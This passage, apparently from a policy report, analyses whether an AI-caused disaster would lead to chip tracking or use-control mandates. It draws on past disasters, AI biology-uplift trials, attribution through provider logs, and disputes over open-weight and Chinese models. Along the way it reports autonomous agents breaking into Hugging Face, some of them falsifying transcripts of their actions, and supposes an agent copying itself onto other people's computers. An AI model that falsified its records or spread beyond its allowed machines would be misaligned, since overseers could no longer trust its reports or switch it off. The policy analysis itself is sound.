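Litt's reasoning is very close to Kingdon's, in which officials keep a solution ready until an event makes it politically possible. The other side had a good argument, and Litt publicly conceded part of it that September. According to Inserra (2015), he acknowledged that special access could weaken ordinary users' security and that terrorists could switch to foreign or open-source products. He replied that there were "a lot of sloppy and stupid terrorists out there" (quoted from U.S. News) and that many people don't choose the most secure product. According to the same report, the White House seemed to be leaning against legislation.

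In November 2015 terrorists killed 130 people in Paris, and on 2 December a married couple killed 14 in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not open an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used, and in February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help. Apple refused and explained why in a public letter. *Crypto Wars 2.0* (McLaughlin, 2017) says the government reported on 28 March that the FBI had got into the phone without Apple's help, so the courts never settled the dispute.

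In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein published a draft bill that would have required companies to provide readable data when a court ordered it. The White House did not support it, and the Senate never voted on it. Litt was right that an attack could bring the issue back and that advocates would have a proposal ready, but he was less accurate about how Congress would respond. His own condition helps explain why, because the FBI's success made it much harder to argue that investigators needed a new law.

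Access to the phone could not have prevented the shooting either, since the FBI wanted that access only afterwards. Opponents could argue that Congress would be weakening the security of every iPhone to investigate a crime that had already happened.

### What separates the mandates from the failures

All four mandates used technology that already existed in some form, and the two collisions show how much this can matter. But existing technology was not enough to produce a mandate, because tracers existed too. A remedy also didn't need to fit the disaster perfectly. Double hulls would not have prevented the Alaskan spill, and Congress required markers in plastic explosives after attacks with other kinds of bomb.

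A better dividing line is whether the feature would prevent or reduce harm, or mainly help people investigate it. TCAS, double hulls, explosive markers and unique passwords all make the next disaster less likely or less severe. Tracers and access to phones would mostly help investigators. They might also prevent some attacks by deterring criminals, but that benefit is less certain than stopping two planes from colliding. Ammonium nitrate controls are the exception, because they stalled even though they could have prevented a bombing.

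The opponents' reasons also mattered. Oil companies were much more powerful than the opponents of explosive markers, but they objected mainly to the cost, which was small for each customer. The National Research Council estimated that double hulls would add about $30 billion to the cost of building and running the world's tanker fleet over 20 years, or roughly 10 cents per barrel. In the disputes over explosive markers and encryption, opponents argued that the feature itself was dangerous. Gun owners feared unstable powder and government records, and Apple warned that criminals could exploit any way into its phones. Legislators can respond to complaints about cost by extending the deadline, but that would not have addressed these fears.

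A government also needs a way to enforce the rule on people who want to avoid it. The United States could keep noncompliant tankers out of its ports and noncompliant airliners out of its airspace, but it had no similar way to stop a terrorist from downloading a foreign messaging app.

### How often disasters lead to mandates

Seven proposals are too few to test several conditions at once, especially when two of them followed the same bombing. The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember disasters that changed the law, so a different selection could easily weaken the pattern. The classifications are debatable too, since someone could count the American law on plastic explosives as a response to Oklahoma City rather than Lockerbie.

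Hardware mandates look rarer when every accident of one kind is counted. The FAA's account of the San Diego and Cerritos mid-air collisions lists 14 others in the United States between 1949 and 1972. Of these 16 collisions, only Cerritos led to compulsory collision-avoidance equipment. The list may be incomplete, in which case the true share would be lower. But one of the earlier collisions, the Grand Canyon disaster, led to much better radar control and started the long effort to build a warning system.

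The US accident investigation board had also called for the equipment before Congress finally required it. From 1967 until its report on the Cerritos collision, the board issued 116 recommendations about mid-air collisions and near misses. It considered 56 of them relevant to Cerritos, including its calls for that equipment.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that different kinds of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill because its harm was hard to see and opinion about nuclear power was already polarised. This agrees with the research on single events that DeLeo and colleagues cite. The chance that any one disaster leads to a particular hardware mandate is probably low, though this evidence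 doesn't give a reliable percentage for AI.

### AI chips compared with these cases

Chip tracking meets several of the conditions. The technology exists and is cheap, and many chips could get it through software, so it resembles TCAS more than a double hull. The US government could use its control over the leading chip designers to enforce a rule abroad, much as it used access to American ports for tankers, although this would work less well against Chinese chips. The industry has objected mainly on grounds of feasibility and cost, concerns that a longer deadline can partly address.

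But for most AI attacks, chip tracking has the same weakness as tracers. It might help investigators find the computers behind an attack, but it would not have stopped anyone from using them. The exception is an attack run on smuggled chips, which better tracking might have kept from the attackers.

Use control could prevent or limit harm, but the technology is still immature, as collision warning was in 1978. It would also face objections like Apple's, since anyone who stole the licensing keys could shut down other people's computers. Workload reporting would mostly help investigators rather than prevent harm, and it raises privacy objections.

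If a major AI incident happened in January 2027 and Congress moved as quickly as it did after Cerritos, it would pass a law in May 2028. Airlines then needed six years to comply, and the same period for chips would end in May 2034. Software tracking could be rolled out much faster, and companies replace chips far sooner than ships or aircraft. Even so, the quickest federal mandate among these cases took 16 months to pass, far longer than a government would need to order the shutdown of a closed model.

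A second incident might matter more than the first. The mid-air collision over San Diego led to a programme to develop collision-avoidance equipment, but airlines were given a deadline to install it only after another collision over Cerritos. The oil spill bill was also stalled until another tanker caught fire. If AI followed this pattern, an early disaster could bring research money and voluntary standards for use control, and a later one could make use control compulsory once engineers had a version that worked.

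## How attribution would steer the response

After the Cerritos collision, investigators could establish which aircraft were involved and what equipment each carried. An AI incident may leave much less evidence. If hospital networks fail in several cities, the damage will be obvious immediately, but officials may need months to find out whether an AI system caused it, and Congress may choose a response before then.

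Attribution means establishing that an AI system took part, which model it was, who was responsible, and whose chips it ran on. Investigators could learn some of these without the others. They might recover a suspect's conversations with a chatbot without learning who had paid for the attack, or identify a hostile government without finding the computers it used. Each possible response depends on different findings.

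| Response | What officials need to know, or believe |
|---|---|
| Emergency money, network repairs, DNA screening | How the attack did its harm; nothing about AI |
| Testing or reporting duties for all leading developers | That an AI system contributed seriously |
| An order to suspend one model | Which model it was and who can switch it off |
| Prosecution, sanctions or military retaliation | Who was responsible |
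| Tracking of exported chips | That the system ran on smuggled or missing chips |
| Tracking or use control for all chips | That the system ran on chips at home that officials could not find or nobody could stop |

A chip mandate is easiest to justify when officials know, or most people think they know, whose chips the system ran on. If investigators traced a cyberattack to 2,000 smuggled chips in a foreign warehouse, a senator could plausibly say that tracking would have exposed them. If the attack ran in a well-known American cloud company's data centre, the senator would have to justify tracking by pointing to a hypothetical future attack.

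Supporters could also argue that the failure to find the chips shows why the government needs records of them. Supporters of phone access and explosive tracers had a similar argument, but investigators managed without either. The argument for chip records would work only if an investigation failed publicly for lack of them.

### What a model contributed to a biological attack

A suspect's chat history would prove that AI was involved in a biological attack, but not that it made a difference, because the attacker might have learned the same things from a textbook. To blame the model, investigators would have to show that it contributed something the attacker lacked. Researchers call this contribution uplift, and they measure it by giving AI to some people and not to others.

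*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

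Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. But the AI group tended to get further before failing, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value at the low end would mean that AI was a hindrance.

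These ratios allow a rough estimate of how often AI would have been decisive. If AI makes success *r* times as likely, then:

minimum share of successful AI users who needed the AI = 1 − 1 ÷ *r*

Suppose 100 people succeed without AI, and 142 succeed in an equally large group that has it. At least 42 of those 142, or about 30%, owe their success to the AI. The share could be higher if AI also misled some people who would otherwise have succeeded. At the top of the plausible range, the minimum share rises to 62%. On the central estimate, a defence lawyer could fairly say the trial does not show that a typical successful novice needed the chatbot. Investigators would have better evidence about a particular attacker, such as what the person asked, where they had been stuck and whether they followed the answer.

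AI helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's because the researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

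The difference between these results might mean that laboratory skill is the real obstacle, but bad advice from the models also explains some of the failures in the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a November reanalysis of the trial, looked at a task that began with a choice of materials, which participants could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but according to their notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded at the part that needed practical skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the trial models' mistakes.

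The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence about an attack in 2027. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials every six months, because long studies cannot keep up with new model releases. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory.

Newer studies are quicker but smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus with either the company's new model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and the trial tested only planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects earlier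 results, which conflict. Two trials from 2024 found no significant effect, while another measured a 2.53-fold improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Most of this research concerns novices, who may not be the most likely attackers. People with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. That would make attribution harder, because investigators would struggle to show that a trained attacker could not have succeeded without AI.

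After an attack, experts could cite respectable studies on either side of whether AI had contributed. Politicians might act before the experts agree. Canada's government summoned OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting without proof that ChatGPT had contributed to it. A chat history would probably be enough to start a debate about AI developers, but it would do little to support the case for a chip mandate, because the attacker's questions would have gone to a company's servers along with those of millions of other customers.

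### The anthrax letters and the law that followed

The anthrax attacks of 2001 are a good test of whether legislators wait for attribution. That September and October, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Officials announced the first case on 4 October. According to the Congressional Research Service, senators introduced a bipartisan bill six weeks later. The House introduced its own on 11 December and passed it the next day by 418 votes to 2. President Bush signed the final version on 12 June 2002, just over eight months after the announcement.

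At that point the FBI did not know who was responsible. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators in the early years could not tell whether the attacker was a foreign state, a terrorist organisation or an American acting alone. They spent more than 600,000 hours on the case and had to wait for new genetic tests, which by 2007 had traced the spores to a single flask in an army laboratory.

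On 6 August 2008, more than six years after the law, the government named Bruce Ivins, the researcher who kept the flask, as the only person responsible (Taylor, 2008, *Remarks Prepared for Delivery by U.S. Attorney Jeffrey Taylor at Amerithrax Investigation*). Ivins had died a week earlier, so no court tested the evidence. Two weeks later, officials conceded that they would probably never dispel every doubt about the case (CIDRAP News, 2008, *FBI says it easily replicated anthrax used in attacks*).

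Congress could act without knowing the culprit because most of the law did not depend on who it was. The law authorised $2.4 billion for 2002, mainly for vaccines, emergency medical supplies and public health. It also gave regulators more power over imported food and made water companies assess their vulnerabilities. Much of it extended a public health law from 2000, as Kingdon would have expected. One part did put new duties on the source of the weapon, requiring laboratories and individuals that held dangerous pathogens to register. Registration makes sense whether a spy, a terrorist or an employee takes the spores, though it might not have stopped Ivins, whose job was to work with anthrax.

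But Congress did know that the weapon was anthrax, which doctors had identified within days. No blood test can reveal that an attacker consulted an AI model. After an AI-assisted attack, Congress could pass a law on vaccines and DNA suppliers before anyone found the attacker's chat history. If investigators established AI's role a year later, supporters of AI rules would have to persuade a Congress that believed it had already responded.

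The early suspicions about the anthrax letters were wrong, and they seem to have affected foreign policy more than they affected the 2002 law. The letters carried the date of the September 11 attacks and praised Allah. ABC News reported that the spores contained an additive that pointed to Iraq, and a leading medical journal called the powder "weapons grade". An investigation in Time found that both claims were inaccurate and that neither ABC nor the journal had retracted them.

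Christopher Meyer, Britain's ambassador in Washington at the time, testified in 2009 that the anthrax scare had "steamed up" the Bush administration and helped turn attitudes against Saddam Hussein, according to Emptywheel's *anthrax attack used to justify the iraq war* (2009). That is one diplomat's recollection, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the letters from that of September 11. Another mistaken suspicion, of the scientist Steven Hatfill, came too late to influence the law. He became widely known as a person of interest only in August 2002, and the FBI later excluded him.

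A false belief about chips could have a more direct effect on legislation. Suppose that a week after a blackout, unnamed officials say the attackers used smuggled Nvidia processors in China. Congress already has a tracking bill, and many members worry about smuggling, so a stronger version of the bill could pass in months. If investigators later found that the attackers had rented the chips legally in Virginia, Congress would have little reason to repeal a law that many members had wanted before the attack.

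### Cyberattacks and provider logs

After a cyberattack that used an AI model, the model's provider may be able to tell quickly that its model was involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how providers screen conversations automatically in real time, send suspicious ones for slower checks, and periodically review stored logs for anything they missed. Anthropic itself discovered the activity in the 2025 espionage campaign, so it was clear from the start which model the attackers had used.

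The logs connect an attack to an account, but the account's owner may be harder to identify. Attackers can give a false name, steal someone's password or buy access through another company. They can also divide the work among several models, so each provider sees only a harmless-looking part. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident are often spread among cloud providers, software companies and other businesses, with no single company seeing them all. Investigators would still need payment records, intelligence and ordinary police work to find out who was behind the account.

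Investigators could much more easily establish whose chips the model ran on. A provider knows which data centres it uses, and large companies usually own them. This weakens the case for chip mandates, because the logs that identify the model would also show that nobody had hidden the chips. Officials could order the provider to close the account and add safeguards, but they would learn nothing new from a location check.

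If no provider could find the attack in its logs, suspicion would move to models that people run on their own machines. Officials might then infer that a hostile group had a secret stock of chips, even though the attackers could have rented chips under a false name or used a model small enough to run on a few ordinary computers. Smuggled chips could therefore become a popular explanation even though the search of the logs had produced no evidence of them.

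### Autonomous agents

When the intruder is an autonomous agent, the victim may see only unusual requests from rented servers. The public learned whose agents had broken into Hugging Face only when OpenAI disclosed it. A developer can compare the intruder's behaviour with records of its own tests, which outsiders don't have. The Philadelphia police had even less evidence, since the false tip from Claude looked like spam.

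The developer's own records may also be unreliable. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified transcripts of their actions. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of today's agents may not support a proper investigation, and that events are particularly hard to reconstruct when many agents work together.

This gives the developer a lot of influence over the response. It may be the first to know about an incident, and it has legal and commercial reasons to delay disclosing it. It can then describe the event as a test that went wrong or as a loss of control, and legislators will start from that description. Even an honest disclosure favours model-level rules, because the company has identified itself as responsible and its chips are in data centres that officials can already find.

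The exception would be an agent that had copied itself to other people's computers. The developer could identify the model but not where it was running. Officials would urgently want to know whose chips it was using and how to stop them. That would be the best case for use control that attribution could provide, but it would require evidence that the agent was running on other machines. If the agent had only sent commands to them from the developer's own data centre, the developer could end the incident by switching it off.

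### Gaps in incident reporting

Incident-reporting laws should make attribution faster, but most duties in the EU and California apply only after serious harm. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, the EU gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days in other cases. Neither the EU nor California has a general requirement to report near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting them, although other dangerous industries have one.

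Reports of near misses would help with attribution because they would show investigators how an agent behaves before an emergency. If a developer had reported three small escapes that used the same method, investigators of a fourth would know which company to call first. Without those reports, they would have to ask every developer and trust the answers.

Outsiders find most of the AI failures that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had exposed 95% of them. It found no sign of a report in 82.9% of the cases where the EU's duty to report serious incidents seemed to apply.

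The second figure probably makes companies look worse than they were. The sample starts four years before the EU adopted its law, and software classified the cases using public accounts, which would not mention a confidential report. The sample also omits incidents that companies fixed before anyone else noticed. Because the study excluded malicious misuse, it provides little evidence about terrorism or hacking, where a provider's own monitoring may matter more.

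Reporting the cause of an incident late could do as much damage as not reporting it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars in a public database. In the anthrax case, both houses of Congress had passed their versions of the bill within 77 days of the first announcement. A finding on day 170 would have reached legislators while they were reconciling the two versions. Car accidents are very different from attacks, and a few very late reports may have raised the mean, but even a finding delayed half as long would have come after both votes.

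Weak evidence can also gain authority as people repeat it. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal AI Incident Database blog post that said deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported on it under a headline that called the post a study. The database relies on media reports, so a rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI is more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are more interested in it. After a disaster, an advocate could use that rise to support almost any bill.

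### What chip records could add

A government register of chip locations would be most useful when investigators had traced an attack to a data centre but did not know who owned the machines inside. They would still need the data centre's records to identify the customer who was renting those machines at the time.

A register could also show which chips had disappeared. If 500,000 exported chips normally reported their locations and 3,000 of them stopped in the month before an attack, investigators would have a much shorter list of owners to question. But most of those 3,000 might be broken, switched off or disconnected for maintenance, and a leaked list could start the kind of false story that followed the anthrax letters. A smuggler who had copied a chip's secret key could also keep a false location in the register.

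Workload reporting could check a developer's account of what its agents had done. If the company's logs accounted for 10,000 hours of chip use on the night of an incident, but signed readings from the same chips showed 12,000, the logs would be missing 2,000 hours of use. An agent that could rewrite its transcripts would find it much harder to change readings from a protected part of the chip. However, the total hours would not identify which model was running or what it was doing.

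None of these records would help much with a biological attack. Even a few hundred chatbot conversations use very little computation, and the provider runs them on chips shared with many other users. Investigators would do better to check the provider's logs, the suspect's laptop and the DNA supplier's order book.

Better records might also weaken the case for a further tracking mandate, by showing that an attack had run on legally owned chips that had passed every location check. That finding would be a much better argument for workload reporting or use control. If the Chip Security Act passes in December and Commerce meets its deadlines, investigators could have some of this evidence for exported chips from 2028.

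## Whether the system was open-weight, domestic or foreign

Once investigators have identified the model, the US government's options depend on who made it and whether anyone can still switch it off. In this version of the hospital attack, criminals set AI agents on hospital networks in several American cities, and the agents work out how to break in and shut the systems down. The cases that follow involve the same harm but different models.

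### One attack, four models

If the agents ran on a closed American model, officials would need to contact one company, which could suspend the criminals' accounts or withdraw the model within hours. The Commerce Department can already compel a withdrawal. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department's June export controls led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. State laws and the EU's AI Act would also apply to the developer, as would the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed it. A chip mandate would add little because the chips would be in data centres that officials already knew about, and use control would matter only if the developer refused to act or had lost control of the model.

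If the criminals had downloaded an open-weight American model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Meta's Muse Glimmer, they would still have their copy after the developer deleted the official one and Hugging Face took down the file. A useful order would have to go to whoever owned the machines running the model, perhaps a cloud company that had rented them out without knowing what they were for. California's SB 53 would have required the developer of a large enough model to assess its risks before release, but could not help after release. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a company that only gave its model away, and a company it did cover could shut down only its own service.

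A closed Chinese model would also be beyond US control, but for a different reason. Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, was closed for eleven days, from its launch on July 16, 2026 until the release of its parameters on July 27. Moonshot or the Chinese government could have shut it down in that time, but the United States could not have ordered either of them to. It could have pressed app stores and payment companies to drop the service. That would have stopped many ordinary customers, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) points out that anyone can get around a website block with a VPN, which disguises the user's location. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to keep American users out, but criminals would be unlikely to identify themselves as American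 users.

The EU's AI Act would apply to a Chinese developer that sold its model in Europe. American state laws might legally apply too, but a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. If the model ran on exported American chips with use control, that feature could give Washington its only way to shut the model down.

If the model were Chinese and open-weight, the government could give orders to American companies that host or use it, but those orders would not affect the copy that was attacking the hospitals. Many American companies use such models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

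| Model | Whom Washington could order | Model-level rules that apply | What tracking adds | What workload reporting adds | What use control adds | Easiest response politically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, American | The developer | State laws, EU law, kill-switch bills | Almost nothing | A check on the developer's logs | A backup if the developer cannot stop the model | Suspend the model, then require shutdown controls |
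| Open-weight, American | Hosts and cloud companies | Duties before release | Owners of suspect machines, if domestic chips are covered | Very little | A way to stop the machines, if small servers are covered | Repair networks; make cloud companies check customers |
| Closed, Chinese | App stores, payment companies and any American host | EU law, if sold in Europe | Evidence of smuggled chips | Evidence of heavy use of exported chips | An off switch for exported chips | Sanctions and tighter chip exports |
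| Open-weight, Chinese | American hosts and business users | EU law for the developer; little for downloaded copies | Owners of suspect machines abroad; evidence of smuggling | Signs of large training runs abroad | The same as for an American open-weight model | Limits on hosting; tracking of exported chips |

An open-weight model's country of origin makes a great difference in Congress, though it makes almost no difference to stopping the attack, because a downloaded file runs the same way wherever it came from. After an attack with Nvidia's Nemotron, a senator who wanted to restrict open-weight models would be proposing a rule against Nvidia and Meta, whereas after an attack with the Chinese model Kimi, the rule would be against China.

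### Why running a model takes so little hardware

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so people who want to stop one naturally look to the chips it needs. Unfortunately for them, running a finished model takes very few. The main requirement is enough memory to hold its parameters:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Engineers can often compress each parameter to four bits (half a byte) without losing much accuracy. A model with one trillion parameters then needs about 500 GB. Kimi K2.5, the model before K3, had about that many parameters, judging by the comparison in 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026). A standard server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for the model's working memory. If the chips are H100s that rent for $2 an hour each, the server costs $16 an hour.

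K3 is bigger, at 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi. The download is 1.56 TB, according to TechNews 科技新報's *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), so it would need three of these servers, or 24 chips, which would rent for about $8,000 a week. The headline of Martindale's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026) states that K3 "still needs serious hardware to deploy at scale". That is true for a company with a million customers, but a criminal gang would need only enough hardware for its own use.

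Even an attack with many agents would need dozens of chips rather than thousands. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it writes, and K3 activates only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. At a tenth of their rated speed, 24 H100s could generate about 11,500 tokens a second, or nearly ten for each of 1,200 agents, the number involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Memory would probably run out first, since the three servers have only 360 GB to spare, so the attackers might want several times as many chips.

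Training is completely different. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to how Moonshot built the model, says the company has not disclosed how many chips or tokens it used, but thinks it had thousands of chips of the H100's generation. A common rule of thumb gives the scale:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Five thousand H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would take about three and a half months to do this, while the 24 chips that can run the finished model would take 62 years.

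Chip controls could seriously delay the next Kimi model but do very little about models already released. A chip-tracking law passed after the hospital attack might keep smuggled chips from Moonshot's successors, but anyone who had already downloaded K3 could keep using it.

A rule meant to stop people from running a dangerous open-weight model would have to cover single servers. The 24 H100s can perform about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly a four-thousandth of the cluster size that Executive Order 14110 made developers report. To catch the gang, the government would have to license or monitor equipment that universities, small companies and hospitals own. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Specialists consulted for the paper thought that if developers could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, regulators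 might have to set their thresholds ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to log and verify more of their lawful customers, including academics and startups.

Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing out of any controls, but that exemption would cover the hospital attackers. Open weights therefore make a chip mandate more attractive but its moderate versions less useful. After an attack by an open-weight model that nobody could stop, some legislators would probably still want use control, the most intrusive grade of mandate, because they would have few other ideas. They would have to apply it to the smallest chip owners.

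### Proposals to limit Chinese models

Officials already have several proposals aimed at Chinese open-weight models, and none is a chip mandate. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. The department also circulated draft rules against the models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Two security agencies discussed an advisory to discourage use of the models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four measures.

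K3's launch revived these efforts within days, although nobody had blamed the model for an attack. K3 was cheap and nearly as good as the best American models. However, a joint British and American government evaluation, reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

The White House's framework for testing advanced models asks developers to submit closed models voluntarily before release and explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A lobbyist told Axios that restrictions on Chinese models were a separate dispute, still under negotiation.

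By late November the administration had narrowed its ambitions. The Treasury Department and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make American companies that use Chinese models disclose this on their websites. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne calls this a "name and shame" approach that would avoid new restrictions, and says officials had so far stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies. Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are investigating American companies that use the models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

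Even a strict ban would be hard to enforce. Copies of a released model spread across public repositories, and a company can run one in a data centre with no internet connection, where no regulator would see it. Companies also retrain these models on their own data, which, according to Tom's Hardware, makes it difficult to define where the Chinese model ends and an American one begins. A ban would also affect the government's own websites, one of which was using an Alibaba model in September to help people search proposed federal regulations. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

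Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes safety tests for all models, wherever they were developed. A developer could sell or release a model in the United States only if it passed tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. This is fairer than a ban on Chinese models and would also cover dangerous American ones. Companies that want American customers would take the tests, but, as with a ban, criminals would still download models that hadn't passed.

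Alexander thinks an American ban on hosting the models would not be very effective, but a Chinese ban on producing them would be. A Chinese ban may not be far-fetched. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models, and doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate hacking tools that anyone can download. Rising training costs could also end open-weight releases. Alexander puts the training cost of the newest open-weight models at more than $100 million and wonders whether companies would still give a model away if it cost $10 billion. *Plan A* would stop both the United States and China from training new open-weight models after 2030.

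### The September advisory on distillation

The government's most detailed accusation against Chinese developers concerns how they train their models. In a September 2026 joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) used distillation to extract restricted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, though the agencies accept it as a legitimate research technique.

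According to the advisory, the companies sent millions of requests through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Their systems switched to another route automatically when an American company blocked one. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

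The advisory says the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly stresses that this does not mean the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI.

The agencies recommended that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These measures all apply to models and accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes similar changes that Anthropic made in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning.

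Distillation complicates the case for chip controls. The advisory says it makes training a leading model much faster and cheaper, so a developer that copies well may need fewer chips than one that starts from nothing. How much of a model's performance comes from distillation is disputed, even at the companies that complain about it. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think it could account for K3's performance. K3 is so large that Moonshot would have needed thousands of chips to train it even with a great deal of help from Claude.

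After an attack with a Chinese model, politicians could also blame distillation, and they could respond to it without requiring a new feature in chips. They could say that an American company had let a rival copy its most dangerous abilities, and require American developers to guard their models' outputs. Or they could say that China stole the technology, which would make sanctions a more natural response.

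### The defence of open weights

The best argument for open release comes from the Hugging Face break-in. The company first tried to investigate the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards hindered the work. The investigation required sending the models real attack commands, and their developers could not tell whether they were helping a victim or a hacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own machines. The model helped to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company. A hospital under attack might want to do the same, and a hosting ban passed after the previous incident could make that harder.

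Defenders of open models also worry about competition. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Open and closed models compete partly on price. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek charges $0.87 for a million output tokens from one of its best models, while Anthropic charges $50 for the same number from Fable 5.

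On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter asking Washington not to rush into restrictions on open weights. By 28 July it had 133 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026). Nvidia's position is especially important because it sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it has reasons to oppose both a limit on open weights and a rule that would make them harder to run.

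However, anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and Uren cites research from May that found this quick and easy. Uren opposes a ban but expects open-weight models to be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face before long. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. By that estimate, an open-weight model could match the best closed models of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027, although K3's weak results in hacking suggest it may take longer.

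Open models benefit defenders, but that doesn't settle who could stop one that was doing serious harm. A single bad incident could split the coalition that supports open models. Microsoft and Google are supporters, but they also run clouds and closed models, and they might accept a limit on open releases if the alternative was government tracking of every chip they own.

### Why foreign blame leads to exported chips

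Six days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. After a Chinese model embarrassed American companies, it took a senior official less than a week to connect it to exported chips.

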